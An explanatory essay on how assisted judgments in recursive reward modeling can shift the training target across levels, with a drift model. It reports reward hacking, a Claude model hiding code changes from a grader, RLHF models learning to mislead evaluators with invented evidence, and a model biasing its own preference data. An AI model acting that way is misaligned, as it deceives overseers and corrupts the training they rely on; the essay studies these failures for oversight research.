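# Target drift across levels of recursive reward modeling

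## How recursive reward modeling works and where its target could shift

Recursive reward modeling is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks that are too large or too technical for a person to judge alone. One AI system helps a person judge the work of a second system, the second system learns from those judgments, and it then helps the person judge a third. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind described the method in 2018 as an approach to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their users intend. A person still makes every judgment, however capable the systems become, but from the second round on, an AI system helps form it. If that help biases the judgments slightly each time, later systems may learn to pursue a goal the user never intended.

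### Reward modeling

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most real tasks have no score, and a badly chosen one teaches the system the wrong behavior. Jan Leike, who then led DeepMind's agent alignment team, recalled an example in the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). OpenAI had trained a boat-racing program to collect points from buoys along the course. Some buoys in a small lagoon kept reappearing, so the boat circled there and never finished the race.

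Reward modeling supplies a learned score for tasks that lack one. A person judges samples of a system's behavior, for instance by picking the better of two. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these judgments to score behavior the person has not seen, and its scores serve as the reward for training the system. The person doesn't have to be able to do the task. Leike, for example, can recognize a backflip on video but could not perform one. The person also doesn't have to judge every attempt, which would be impractical because the system may need weeks to master one Atari game.

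*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the recursive version, emphasizes that reward modeling separates what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. Anyone who understands the reward model knows what the training pushes toward, even while the system still performs poorly. The "target" in target drift is the standard that the reward expresses.

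### The 2018 proposal

Ordinary reward modeling fails once the user can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, corporate networks, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects show up late. In their remedy, the user first trains an agent, A₁, with unaided feedback on a task simple enough to judge directly. A₁ then helps the user judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. The user still gives the verdicts, which train a reward model whose scores train A₂. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ. Each round is a level of the recursion, and a verdict the user gives with an AI system's help is an assisted judgment.

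The help can be a summary, background information, or the solution to a sub-problem that the user has separated out. In the comments on the forum post *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), Leike described a more adversarial form, in which one agent proposes a plan, the other names the plan's largest weakness, and the user decides whether the weakness is real and how much it matters.

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it properly, the user would have to read all of each novel, which is slow and expensive. So an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs covers one aspect of the book, requires writing far less text than a novel, and is something most educated people could do.

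The assistant is itself trained by reward modeling, so it could have a helper of its own. For example, a user can't check an assistant's summary of character development across an 800-page manuscript without reading the manuscript. A simpler helper could find the passages in which a given character appears, and the user can check its work by looking at a page. But if this helper misses scenes that mention a character only by nickname, the user compares summaries with only the passages it found and approves summaries that leave those scenes out. The novel-writing agent then earns high scores for books whose characters look well developed in such summaries, and the user never notices a problem.

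In recursive reward modeling, the assistant's task differs from the task being evaluated. For example, an assistant might summarize a novel to help a human judge the agent that wrote it. Drift can therefore change form between levels. If the summarizer makes an error, the novelist learns to write whatever kind of novel scores better because of it, which may look nothing like the original error.

Leike and colleagues describe the agents one after another for clarity, but they add that it might make more sense in practice to train them all jointly, so that each one trains on the kind of input it will actually get. The agents might share parameters (the learned numbers inside a network) or even be copies of a single agent in different roles. The levels are then no longer trained in sequence, and a helper can easily share a blind spot with the agent it helps to judge.

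For a task with many aspects, the chain becomes a tree. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example of designing a computer chip, where one helper reports on speed, another reports on heat, and the user combines the reports into a verdict. Nobody could consult the whole tree about every attempt, so a single reward model learns to predict what the people and helpers in it would conclude. At the lowest level, a person must be able to judge the results directly. Leike expected that many tasks would need a depth of "three, or five, or something like that".

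At higher levels, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the user's contribution becomes coarser and more abstract, and that automated systems fill in more of the detail once the user trusts them to. They compare this to a company in which managers assess the people who report to them and the chief executive gives instructions from the top. They also warn that if the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the task, the new agent may push that aspect in any direction. Similarly, a company neglects what no manager has to assess. Researchers sometimes picture the limit of such a process as HCH, an endless tree of people consulting copies of the same tree. Whether the user would endorse that tree's verdicts is a separate question.

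### Whether judging is easier than doing

The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior, where "easier" may mean needing less labor or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, each helper can have a simpler job than the agent it helps to judge, and the process can be repeated for harder tasks. Leike and colleagues note an exception for yes-or-no questions, which they address by having the user also ask for an explanation. They also cite the widespread belief among computer scientists that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. This is some encouragement, but it concerns exact checks of formal solutions, and a person using a plot summary to evaluate a story is not making that kind of check.

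The recursion also needs the assumption to hold at each level, so that judging a judgment is easier than making one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 university graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, the graduates answered 66% correctly on their own. Those who first saw two other people's solutions reached 83%, those who also saw two critiques of the solutions reached 91%, and adding a further level of critique raised the score to 94%. Part of that gain comes from extra labor. A majority vote among independent solvers, with about the same total effort, got 86%, so the benefit of the critiques is closer to 8 points than to the full gain over working alone.

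The results differed when people judged AI output on questions that were too hard for most of them. With the larger of two Qwen models, accuracy in mathematics went from 69% at the first order of critique to 70% at the second and 66% at the third. The last drop is about three questions in 64 and could be chance, although accuracy dipped in the same way with a smaller model in both mathematics and English. Wen and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts, so their results bear on the assumption but do not show what a next system would have learned.

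OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that an AI code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When the reviewer had less computation, though, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also included only bugs that people had already found. Reviewing code does seem to take less computation than writing it, but this advantage may be smaller for the output of capable models, where recursive reward modeling would need it.

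### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues suggest that an argument similar to mathematical induction could show that the whole hierarchy of agents is aligned. Induction proves a statement for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first number, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. In the hierarchy, the user judges the first agent, A₁, directly, so if reward modeling works, A₁ is aligned. If Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, the user gets good help in judging Aₖ, so Aₖ is aligned too.

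They add the condition that accumulated errors stay bounded, which they call an important open question. A narrow agent's mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or the training might correct itself, for example by using several agents side by side or by training agents to look for such mistakes and counteract them.

Nearly all the difficulty lies in that condition. No trained system is exactly aligned, so each level can at best be aligned up to a small error, and small errors can add up over many levels. The argument holds only if the error stays under one fixed limit at every level. Whether it does depends on how much error carries over from one level to the next and how much new error each level adds.

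Paul Christiano is an alignment researcher whose framework of iterated amplification includes recursive reward modeling as a special case. In the discussion under Vika's post, he divided the inductive step further into helping the overseer and training a new agent. The hope, he wrote, is that helping preserves alignment, that training also preserves it as long as the overseer is "smart enough" relative to the agent, and that the help makes the overseer smart enough. He expected almost all of the difficulty to end up in one of the two parts. The target can shift in both, since an assistant can sway the user's verdict and a reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from a sound verdict.

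A year after the proposal, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the second level may be less accurate than the bottom one "because their training signal is slightly off". His team had not done much work on how such errors build up. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI, gives the example of an evaluator prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Such an evaluator could help train a worse agent at the next level, which would then help train a worse successor.

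### What counts as drift

Judging whether a target has shifted requires a baseline. The user's actual verdicts can't serve as one, because the assistance may have changed them. An older objection to using them comes from Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, who argued in a comment on Vika's post that people judge well only within a fairly narrow range of situations. Dai imagined a user whose preferences give sensible answers inside that range and random extrapolations outside it. An agent that faithfully carried out the random extrapolations would count as aligned under a naive definition, but few people would accept that. Leike agreed that the problem was important but placed it outside the scope of the paper.

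The standard here is the user's reflective intent, meaning what the original user would want judged good after full information and careful thought, free of manipulation. Nobody can observe this directly, and for some questions it may not be very definite. Even so, we can say that assistance distorts a judgment when it shifts that judgment away from reflective intent.

Suppose a user who had read a novel closely and thought it over would score it 60 out of 100, but the same user scores it 66 when given a plot summary. The summary has distorted the judgment by 6 points. If it had instead exposed a contradiction in the story and lowered a hasty score of 70 to 60, the change would have been an improvement. One distorted score does little harm, and random errors in both directions largely cancel when a reward model learns from thousands of scores. But errors that lean the same way remain, and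 after several levels they produce target drift, the gap between what the newest system is trained toward and the user's reflective intent.

Target drift differs from what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap, in which a system has the right target but misses it. That gap can arise when training stalls or when the agent explores too little to find the behavior that the reward favors, and better training helps close it. If the target itself has drifted, better training makes the system more effective at pursuing the wrong target.

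Reward hacking, where an agent exploits loopholes in its reward, is closer to drift. In the Atari game Hero, an agent learned to fire toward a spider and turn away at the last moment, and the reward model scored each shot as if it were about to hit. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, saw Claude hide code changes from an automated grader in order to pass some training exercises. A person who looks at either behavior can see that something is wrong and give corrective feedback, which is how DeepMind dealt with the loopholes in its Atari agents. Drift that comes from distorted judgments is harder to correct this way, because the person reviews the behavior with the assistant's help and still approves it.

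### What laboratories do today

When Leike gave the 2019 interview, the recursive part of the scheme was only an idea. Researchers first tested single levels of assistance. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found many more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics for computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases.

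AI critics are now routine. Trębacz and colleagues report that an AI reviewer checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 was also handling more than 100,000 outside proposals a day. Code authors make changes in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer and OpenAI's code-writing agent are the same underlying model in different roles, much as the 2018 paper allowed. But compared with the reviewer that engineers see, the checks that score code during training flag more, are allowed more false alarms and can use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

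AI graders are also in use, sometimes with no person reviewing their judgments before they are used to train the next model. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses against the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and that these rankings can help train future versions of Claude. In the essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who had by then moved to Anthropic, wrote that the company's best overall measure of alignment in testing relied on one model to probe the system and another to judge the result. He also wrote that Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on supervising hard tasks without a clear test of success, the kind recursive reward modeling was meant for, but had made little progress. A reader replied to the essay with the worry that closely related models make the same subtle errors and so cannot catch each other's.

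No laboratory seems to have published a run of full recursive reward modeling, in which the agent trained at each of several levels helps the user judge the agent at the next. One reason, according to Leike in 2019, is that a good test needs a task too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the systems of the time to learn, and few such tasks existed.

In the nearest case, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to predict the scores. But the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. So the experts also scored the verifier's analyses, and the team used those scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist. Using the meta-verifier in the verifier's training raised the average quality of the analyses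 from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself.

The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof-writing model, whose new proofs were used to retrain the verifier. At first, human annotators labeled these proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses, which is assisted judgment in the sense of the 2018 proposal. In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced all the human ones, which reduced the user's share of the evaluation to zero. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. Experts can still establish whether a proof is right, but they would have much less to check a fantasy novel against.

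Other work shares parts of this structure. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a proof verifier with a meta-verifier as its judge and ties the reward to agreement with expert labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise and run the training of other models, but measured success with public benchmarks, without assisted human judgment. The British AI Security Institute observes in its *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) that AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next generation, and that each generation shapes the next more as its share of the work grows.

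Even the supposedly unaided human judgments at the bottom level may be made with AI help. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do that work.

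## Tracing how an assistant changes the judgment the next model learns from

Suppose a user has to choose between two 800-page drafts of a fantasy novel but doesn't have time to read either. The assistant trained at the previous level reads both and writes a page about each. The user compares the two pages, perhaps follows the assistant's suggestion about which draft is stronger, and picks one. The dataset records both drafts and which one the user picked, and thousands of such pairs train the reward model for the next novel-writing model.

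Distortion can enter at every step. The assistant's page may omit a weakness, and the user may adopt its suggestion without checking. If earlier training rewarded the assistant or the novelist for winning approval, their text may be more persuasive than informative. Each of these problems can change the user's verdict, but even a sound verdict can mislead the next model, because the stored pair records which draft won without the user's reasons.

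### Flaws the assistant leaves out

An assistant can bias a comparison by omitting flaws, even when everything it reports is true. Suppose a user is comparing two drafts with ten flaws each, all in the plot of the first and all in the dialogue of the second. An assistant that catches 80% of plot flaws and 20% of dialogue flaws will list eight for the first draft and two for the second. The user reasonably picks the second, and the reward model learns to penalize bad dialogue only slightly.

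*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind OpenAI's 2022 report on critiques, measured how much a model's critiques help people find flaws in short summaries. People who saw eight critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. For some summaries, writers hid a flaw on purpose. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% of the time with it, so even with help they missed it more than half the time.

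Assistance hardly reduced the accuracy of people's criticisms. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. But people wrote more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. A user who simply counted criticisms would lower a summary's rating for both kinds. When people had help, their average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and most of that drop probably reflects real flaws they would otherwise have missed.

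The model's omissions are harder to measure. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could state the flaw in a critique. They had trained the same model on both tasks, so it should have been able to report any flaw it could detect. But its critiques lagged behind its detection, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out.

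These models date from 2022, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the gap. The incentive behind it is more durable. People who rate an assistant's critiques can penalize a false complaint but not the omission of a flaw they never learn about. A partial solution is to plant flaws, as the experiment did, and reward the assistant for reporting them, but this covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

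The experiment gives no sign that a list of critiques also narrows the user's attention to whatever is on it. People with assistance found 0.24 valid flaws per summary beyond the planted one, compared with 0.18 for people without it, although the margins of error overlap.

### Suggestions the user adopts unchecked

People often accept a suggestion from an automated system even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much such tendencies shift the labels people produce with AI help, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators.

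In the main task, annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and tagged each with any of 20 themes that applied. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Annotators who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the tags GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had given the same excerpts. Other annotators, who saw GPT-4's tags first, chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the tags appeared on the screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this increase.

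Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it. Annotators with suggestions worked no faster than the others and did not fail the built-in comprehension checks significantly more often. They also felt more confident in their answers. But their labels gave a different picture of the community. Unassisted annotators found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's tags as a list found it in 19.

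A majority vote among five annotators removes errors that differ from person to person, but it amplifies an error they all get from the same source. Suppose each annotator has a 45% chance of choosing a certain tag, independently of the others. At least three of them will choose it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority will choose it 84% of the time. A 25-point increase in each annotator's chance of choosing the tag therefore produces a 43-point increase in the majority's, which is about the size of the change in the experiment.

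Assisted labels can also hide the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4's labels against the ones people had made without assistance, GPT-4 scored an average of 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against the ones people had made with its help. A developer who saw only the second score would think the model was much better at the task than a developer who saw only the first.

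None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and GPT-4 may have noticed some that people overlooked. The experiment shows how far an assistant can move a judgment, but perhaps only part of that movement is away from reflective intent. The annotators were also crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subject, and experts may be harder to sway.

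The contractors in the code-review study by McAleese and colleagues were more experienced, with a median of five years of Python, and took about fifty minutes over each review. Those with assistance started from a review that an AI critic had filled in. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. Their reviews missed fewer serious problems than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's own reviews, but more than those of people working alone, so the reviewers filtered out only some of the critic's errors.

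The same team went back to answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. Much of the 18-point difference probably comes from flaws that people had missed. But the critic had picked out the answers it objected to, and there were no verified ratings to check against, so some reviewers may have accepted a confident but mistaken critique of a good answer.

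McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and introduce others, and that new biases could make the trained model worse if they are consistent. The direct test would be to train one model on assisted labels and another on unassisted ones, then compare the results. The researchers considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

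### Persuasion learned from being rewarded for approval

The assistant's errors discussed so far were accidental, but training can also select for text that exploits the user's weaknesses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. People who supervise AI agents for long periods get tired and begin to approve whatever reads fluently. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training favors confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. This is a position paper with no new experiments, so it proposes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

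*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt at an estimate. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for reward modeling followed by training on the scores. In one task, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In a second task, programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a piece of code was correct. The researchers compared evaluators' verdicts on output from the model before and after reward training.

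Training made the output more convincing without making it noticeably more correct. Among items the model got wrong both before and after training, the share that evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the stories with one reward model, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On code, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, the model gave better-sounding evidence for wrong answers, some of it invented, and wrote convoluted programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tried. When the team rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

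These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was given none of the story. The model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers sound right. On the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off.

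Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with one of the two reward models, using a newer language model and giving both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text was therefore not the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human evaluations or test the other two settings. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems that learned from user feedback.

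The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore a poor guide to ordinary, competent training. They may be more relevant to recursive reward modeling than the critique suggests. A reward that depends on a text the judge has not read is a flaw in a reading test, but it is normal when a user has to judge an 800-page novel. The rerun also supports the case for assistance, because honest answers received more reward than persuasive ones once the judge had access to the facts. Whether an assistant removes the incentive to mislead or adds to it depends on whether its page gives the user that kind of access.

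### Labels that record which answer won but not why

The remaining channel can operate even when the user makes no mistake. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded winners. The formula doesn't include why an answer won, so any feature that winners have more often than losers can raise the score, whether or not anybody wanted it.

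*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tests how far a model can influence the preference data used to train it. The title refers to cases in which this influence causes the training to reinforce an unwanted behavior. The model supplies the answers that annotators compare, so if its better answers are also biased in some way, annotators will keep choosing biased answers when they choose the better ones.

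The researchers created this link deliberately, by first preparing a model so that its more helpful and safer answers tended to mention "AI" needlessly, while its worse answers did not. The word is a harmless stand-in for a bias that would matter. They then put the model through ordinary preference training. For each of 5,120 prompts, the model wrote four answers, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a pair.

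Before training, 19% of the model's answers contained the word. After training with either of two standard methods, all of them did. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better than before, so a developer who tracked only quality would have considered the run successful.

Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. In the reward model's training pairs, however, only the winner contained the word in 41.21% of cases, and only the loser did in 0.12%. So when the word distinguished the two answers, the one containing it won 99.7% of the time. The resulting reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. The average lead was 0.61 points, which by the formula above amounts to a 65% chance of winning.

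To check that this did not depend on an AI annotator, Hahm and colleagues asked 20 people to each pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. In 36.05% of the 993 usable responses, only the best answer contained the word, and in 1.31% only the worst did. People and GPT-4.1 chose the same best answer in only 54% of cases, but their choices linked the word to quality in much the same way. The rise to 100% came from training on GPT-4.1's rankings, since the survey responses were not used as training labels.

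The control experiment removed the link between the word and answer quality by using another version of the model, whose answers were about equally good with and without the word. Only the winning answer contained the word in 5.74% of pairs, and only the losing answer did in 9.21%. This version was tested with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The bias did not grow as N rose from 1 to 16, whereas the same procedure had raised it from 20% to 60% in the original version. This is good evidence that the link with quality drives the effect, although the control did not include the two training methods that had taken the bias to 100%.

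In a third version, the biased answers were barely better than the others, yet the pairs were almost as one-sided. Only the winner had the word in 22.56% of pairs and only the loser in 0.66%, so when just one answer had the word, that answer won 97% of the time. Each pair records which answer won but not by how much, which is why a small advantage in quality can carry so much bias with it. Choosing the best and worst of four answers probably also made the contrast sharper than random pairing would have.

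The bias can spread without a faulty reward model. Four independent reward models preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but they still selected more biased answers in best-of-N sampling because those answers were better. A faulty reward model can also spread the bias to models with no built-in link. Training with a reward model that had learned from the biased pairs raised the use of "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4% in one ordinary model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. A recursion could combine these routes. If an assistant's most useful plot summaries also happened to favor long novels, users would reward those summaries, and the next assistant would favor long novels more.

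Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such links arise without deliberate preparation. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also picked up a political leaning, which makes it plausible that quality and bias sometimes become linked by accident. Nine other built-in biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation, also grew under best-of-N sampling, so the effect isn't limited to one word.

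The team tried three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. Two of them kept the bias from rising above 59% and 67%, respectively, but the answers then improved much less. A record of which answers won lacks the information needed to separate quality from bias. Collecting the reasons for each verdict, as the DeepSeek team did for its proof verifier, would supply some of that information. But if a user relied on an assistant for the reasons, they would leave out whatever the assistant had omitted.

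### How much distortion one level can add

The carry-over, s, is the share of the previous assistant's view that passes into the next judgment, and b is the new distortion that a level adds.

The tagging experiment gives a rough estimate of carry-over. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without seeing them, and 81% to 87% after seeing them. Assuming it still chose the original 40%, it added 41 to 47 of the remaining 60 percentage points, so s was between about 0.68 and 0.78. For a single annotator, s is probably closer to 0.5, because majority voting amplifies a shared tendency. It may be lower still for reviewers who have fifty minutes and enough experience to reject a bad comment, but these studies didn't measure that.

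Added distortion varies much more. When people could check critiques against a short text, the share of invalid criticisms rose by only 2 percentage points, within the noise. Ordinary models trained on biased pairs gained 4 to 11 points of bias, although those pairs came from a model built to produce them. False approvals rose by 18 to 24 points after training in which the reward was based on little or no information about the truth. The 81-point rise in the alignment tampering experiment shows the effect that a strong, deliberate link between quality and bias can have, and is not an estimate of a typical level.

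These numbers measure different things and can't be averaged. For a level where nobody has planted a bias, they support a range from about zero, if users can check the help they get, to somewhat over 20 points if they can't. The tagging study could extend the range to 47 points, but only if every extra tag people accepted was wrong.

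## Working out whether distortions fade, add up or grow

A distortion of two verdicts in a hundred does little harm if the next level removes most of it. If every later level keeps it and adds another two, ten levels produce a shift of twenty in a hundred. A small mathematical model illustrates what determines the outcome, but nobody has measured its two parameters in a full recursion, and real training will not follow such simple rules.

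### A model with two numbers

In a simplified example, a user would approve 60 of every 100 draft novels after reading them closely. At each level, the user blends their own view, with weight 1 − s, and the previous assistant's view, with weight s, the carry-over. A new system learns from the blended judgments, and training adds a bias b toward approval. For simplicity, the user's own view matches their reflective intent, and s and b are the same at every level.

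With s = 0.5 and b = 0.02, suppose the user judges the first agent without help and approves 60%. Training moves that agent's standard to 62%. At the second level, the blend is 61%, halfway between 60% and 62%, and training moves the standard to 63%. At the third level, the blend is 61.5% and the new standard is 63.5%. Each increase in the standard from one level to the next is half the one before, so the standard never passes 64%.

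If dₖ stands for the drift after level k, the rule is

dₖ = s·dₖ₋₁ + b, starting from d₀ = 0.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives dₖ = b(1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹). The newest bias counts in full, the bias from one level earlier counts s times, the one before that s² times, and so on. Unless s is exactly 1, the sum works out to

dₖ = b(1 − sᵏ)/(1 − s).

When s is below 1, sᵏ shrinks toward zero and drift approaches b/(1 − s), which is the new bias divided by the user's share of the judgment. When s equals 1, the user contributes nothing and drift is simply k times b. The formula also covers a factor above 1, which would mean that each level enlarges the drift it inherits. With b = 0.02, it gives these values:

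| Carry-over or amplification | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.20 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.149 | 0.52 | none |

After two levels, the four cases differ by at most 1.4 verdicts in a hundred, which a small experiment could easily miss. After ten levels, the largest drift is thirteen times the smallest. Finding little drift over a few levels is therefore weak evidence about drift over many.

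The pattern in the last row can't continue forever. By level 14 the formula gives a drift above 1, which is impossible because drift is the fraction of a standard's verdicts that are wrong. A single number also doesn't show that drift can change form between levels.

### How much of the assistant's view people take on

Psychologists have a measure that closely matches s, called the "weight of advice". In experiments, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises their own. The weight is the distance the person moved toward the advice divided by the distance from their first estimate to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when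 it suggested good advice. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54. At these weights, drift would level off at 1.5 to 2.2 times b.

Carry-over is probably higher in recursive reward modeling. People in these experiments commit to an answer before they see any advice, whereas a user who hasn't read the 800-page manuscript has no first answer to hold on to. In the New York tagging experiment, where annotators saw the suggestions from the start, the majority's carry-over was about 0.68 to 0.78, which would put the limit at 3.1 to 4.5 times b.

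Carry-over may also rise from level to level as the tasks get harder. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked 1,500 people across three experiments to estimate how many people were in a photograph. In the first experiment, the weight on advice was 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. Some earlier studies found that difficulty didn't affect people's preference for algorithmic advice, or reduced it, so this isn't settled. But an increase of that size would have a large effect if s were already high. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.65 moves the limit from 2b to 2.9b, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 moves it from 5b to 20b.

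Averages can hide this problem. The doctors ignored the algorithm in 29% of their responses, so their mean weight of 0.54 doesn't mean they consistently moved about halfway toward the advice. Suppose a user decides half the questions alone and copies the assistant on the other half. The average carry-over is 0.5, but after ten levels drift is 0.02 on the first half and 0.20 on the second. That averages 0.11, nearly three times the 0.04 in the table. This happens only if the user defers on the same kinds of question each time, but that seems likely if people defer on whatever they can't check.

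Drift depends on how often people accept the assistant's errors, which they might reject more often than good advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who checked legal requirements with an AI assistant adopted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. For questions on which a model had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People gained mostly by adopting good suggestions, and the help did little to help them catch bad ones.

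Presenting a model's output differently can reduce carry-over, but it sometimes also removes the benefit of assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts relied too much on a model when they saw its full output. Showing people two contrasting outputs as a debate seemed to prevent this, but when the model was right, those who saw the debate did no better than unassisted people. They may have ignored the debate, in which case they would have inherited no drift from the model but also received no help from it.

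### How inherited drift could grow

A factor above 1 requires a process by which distortion at each level increases the distortion at the next. One such process could be the loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which tired reviewers' approvals lead to work that gets even less scrutiny. They did not measure the loop's strength, so the factor of 1.2 in the table is an arbitrary example.

Majority voting can make a distortion grow, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose five annotators each have a 50% chance of approving a certain kind of answer. A small shift in that chance shifts the majority's chance of approving by 1.875 times as much. If each annotator takes on 0.6 of the assistant's lean, the majority takes on about 1.13 times the lean (0.6 × 1.875). When each annotator's chance of approving is already 90%, the multiplier falls from 1.875 to 0.24. Distortions therefore grow this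 way on closely contested questions, and the growth slows once nearly everyone votes the same way, though the drift may already be large by then.

The user's share may also shrink steadily, as Leike and colleagues expect. Suppose the user's share of the verdict is 1/k at level k, so that the user decides everything at the first level, half at the second and a third at the third. The rule becomes

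dₖ = (1 − 1/k)·dₖ₋₁ + b.

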